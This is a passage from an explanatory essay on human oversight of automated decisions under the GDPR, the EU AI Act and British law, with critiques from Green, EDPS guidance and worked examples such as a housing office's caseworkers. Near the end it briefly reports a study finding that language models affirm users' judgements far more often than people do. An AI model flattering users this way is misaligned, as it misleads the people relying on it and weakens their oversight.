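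Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking probably counts as an automated decision about each of the 180. The recruiter chose the cut-off, but she chose it for the whole group and did not assess anyone below it individually. She could test the ranking by reading 20 of the rejected applications, picked at random. If she would have shortlisted several of them, the ranking was missing good candidates. Even with this test, no one would have considered the other 160 applications.

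### What the AI Act requires of makers and users

The GDPR focuses on the person affected by a decision. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds duties for "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", which use them. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover many uses in recruitment, credit assessment, education and public benefits, even if a person makes the final decision.

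| Subject | The provider must | The deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | Give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events (Article 12), and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
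| Problems in use | Correct a system that doesn't comply | Monitor the system, report serious problems and stop using it if it appears dangerous (Article 26) |

Article 14 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access and causal power. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, which is a weaker requirement than showing that people resist the bias when the software is wrong.

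*EU AI Act human oversight*, a practical guide, argues that an overseer lacks real authority if her manager reviews every override as an exception. Inspecting the software alone would not reveal this, because the override button would work and the fault would lie in how her employer treated her.

The Act has a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

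How much a second check helps depends on whether the two people judge independently. Suppose each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches when working alone:

- independent checks: 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of false matches get through
- a second checker who follows the first 80% of the time: 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that when two people assess a case without knowing each other's answer, the first judgement cannot bias the second. A strong resemblance between two faces could still mislead both people. Requiring both to confirm a match also means that more correct matches are rejected than with a single check. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, and their errors are independent, the pair will confirm only 81% (0.90 × 0.90).

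The logs could help show whether such checks took place. For remote biometric identification, they must record who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires records that help trace how the system worked, but it doesn't expressly require a record of what the reviewer opened or how long the review took. Such a record would have been the most useful evidence in the disputes over Cigna's doctors and the Lavender targeting program. The minimum storage period of six months may also be too short. The data protection authority took more than 19 months, from October 2018 to June 2020, to decide OQ's complaint. A company that had deleted its logs after six months would have had little left to show a court.

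It will also be hard to tell whether an organisation complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Like the American insurance rules, the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each case.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies as reasons. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

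- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and access to essential services
- August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that have their own EU safety rules

The amendments also weakened a general duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy" and now only have to take measures to support its development. Until the high-risk duties start, the candidate ranked 140th will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

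### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. These have been in force since February 5, 2026.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement" |
| 22B | Restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records |
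| 22C | Requires safeguards for significant automated decisions |
| 22D | Lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement |

European law prohibits significant automated decisions, with some exceptions. British law now generally allows them, with tighter limits for sensitive data. Under Article 22C, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

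The new definition rules out the simplest workaround, in which an employee approves every result without considering it. Anyone applying the definition must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But the word "meaningful" is still open to interpretation. A caseworker who can only watch a refusal go out, which Chiodo and colleagues would call trivial monitoring, is surely not meaningfully involved. The answer is less clear for a caseworker who reads a summary for two minutes and agrees with the software 97% of the time.

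Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. An applicant refused automatically by software therefore has a specific right to human intervention, but an applicant refused by an official who relied heavily on the same software does not. This difference makes sense if the official would have noticed a mistake. If she would not have, the second applicant has lost that right because of a review that did not help.

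British courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. A British lender could argue that it alone made the decision and that its staff were meaningfully involved. A court would then have to examine what those staff did, and might pay less attention to the credit bureau's role than an EU court would.

### An official's duty to inquire

Public authorities in Britain also have an older duty when a person makes the decision. It comes from a schools case decided in 1976 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. The new council had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original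 plan.

Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on AI. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, a reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority has to find out should depend on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system.

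In the invented housing office, the council might know that its software is right about 95% of claims. Under Huq's approach, it should also ask whether the software works for people with irregular shifts, like the warehouse worker. If the council had never tested this, a caseworker who relied on the software's estimate of the warehouse worker's income might lack information central to a rational decision. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision in court if they can't explain the source and quality of key inputs.

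The duty has narrow limits, however. In a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court explained that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to investigate. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central the system's reliability becomes. Craig's worry seems justified where a council has received a supplier's accuracy figures and sees no reason to ask for more, because a judge might find its trust in those figures unwise but not irrational.

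The Tameside duty also doesn't bind private lenders or employers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the wider British law on AI as "patchy and confused". The committee says developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm.

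### The case against human oversight rules

These laws all assume that a properly involved person can protect people from bad software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that make this assumption, including material on the Allegheny County tool. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others emphasise that officials must keep their discretion. The strictest require meaningful human review, as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition.

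Green first objects that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Policymakers justify human oversight by appealing to rights and dignity, but they rarely cite evidence that it protects either. When they do mention research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to express doubts about human oversight.

The second objection follows from the first. If officials believe that a person will catch a tool's mistakes, they may adopt a faulty tool that they would otherwise reject. The policy also allows agencies and suppliers to shift the blame to junior staff, who become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

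An EDPS example illustrates both objections. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The formal power to override could reassure outsiders that people were in charge, even though the algorithm's category would usually stand.

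Green's first objection is much stronger against the assumption that any reviewer is good enough than as a claim that people never correct software. That claim would be too sweeping, because Allegheny's screeners noticed many families whose scores were wrongly low. But the screeners had an independent source of information and experience of working without the score, and a law that merely requires a human reviewer guarantees neither.

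Green would neither abandon human review nor ban governments from using algorithms. He proposes a two-stage process called institutional oversight:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It must show evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any planned human oversight works.
2. The agency publishes this justification, and cannot use the algorithm until it has passed public review and won approval.

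If the housing office followed this process, it could first give its caseworkers 200 old claims, 40 of them with deliberately wrong recommendations. If the caseworkers corrected only eight of those 40, the council could not tell the public that they would catch the software's mistakes. It would have to improve the software, change how caseworkers review claims or drop the plan.

Approval works only if the people giving it receive honest information, and Australia's Cabinet did not when it approved Robodebt. Publication would let outsiders look for what officials had left out. A council could still publish a weak test that few people had the time or skill to criticise, so the process would need independent experts as well as public comment.

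### Better conditions for reviewers

The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism but thinks organisations can make human oversight more effective. Its guidance, which offers no legal interpretation, recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its suggestions. A council that followed this recommendation could not assume that its software needed fewer safeguards just because a caseworker made the final decision.

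It also recommends giving reviewers enough time, showing them examples of the system's failures during training, and letting them override it without fear of punishment. Outside auditors should check whether these measures work. The guidance mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the program's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure, like any agreement rate, doesn't show how many mistakes the officers missed.

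Airport security already uses planted errors of the kind Mitchell and colleagues propose for people who review AI agents. Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener whether she noticed them. An office that planted false recommendations would have to remove them before they affected a real applicant.

The guidance also describes a study that strengthens Green's first objection. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Giving them more time and a clearer screen would not by itself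 change those priorities.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships because professional expertise does. Reviewers learn from disagreements with colleagues, and developers need to understand how the work is done. Both need contact with the people the decisions affect.

Software can weaken these relationships. A caseworker who would once have asked a colleague about an odd tenancy may instead accept a confidently worded answer on her screen. Banks cites a study that found leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred and trusted models that did so. The housing office could invite the developers to listen as caseworkers discuss a few difficult claims each week. If several caseworkers mentioned warehouse workers whose hours had just changed, the developers might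 find the fault in how the program averaged wages.

These proposals partly answer Green's objection that people are bad at oversight, because they identify causes of failure that an employer can change, such as isolation, lack of time and fear of overriding the software. But neither work shows that all these changes together would make reviewers reliable, and Green's demand for evidence before deployment would apply to these proposals too.

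The EDPS largely agrees with Green that relying on people as a final safeguard can legitimise defective systems. It recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and wants a ban on systems that violate fundamental rights. Banks's approach might lead developers to fix some faults earlier, but good relationships between caseworkers and developers can't settle whether a council should use the tool at all.

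The EDPS also tells organisations not to make reviewers scapegoats, and to investigate the design, training and procedures behind a mistake. This advice addresses Green's complaint about blame, but it isn't binding. The SCHUFA ruling offers firmer protection because it makes a credit bureau responsible for a score that largely determines who gets a loan, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.
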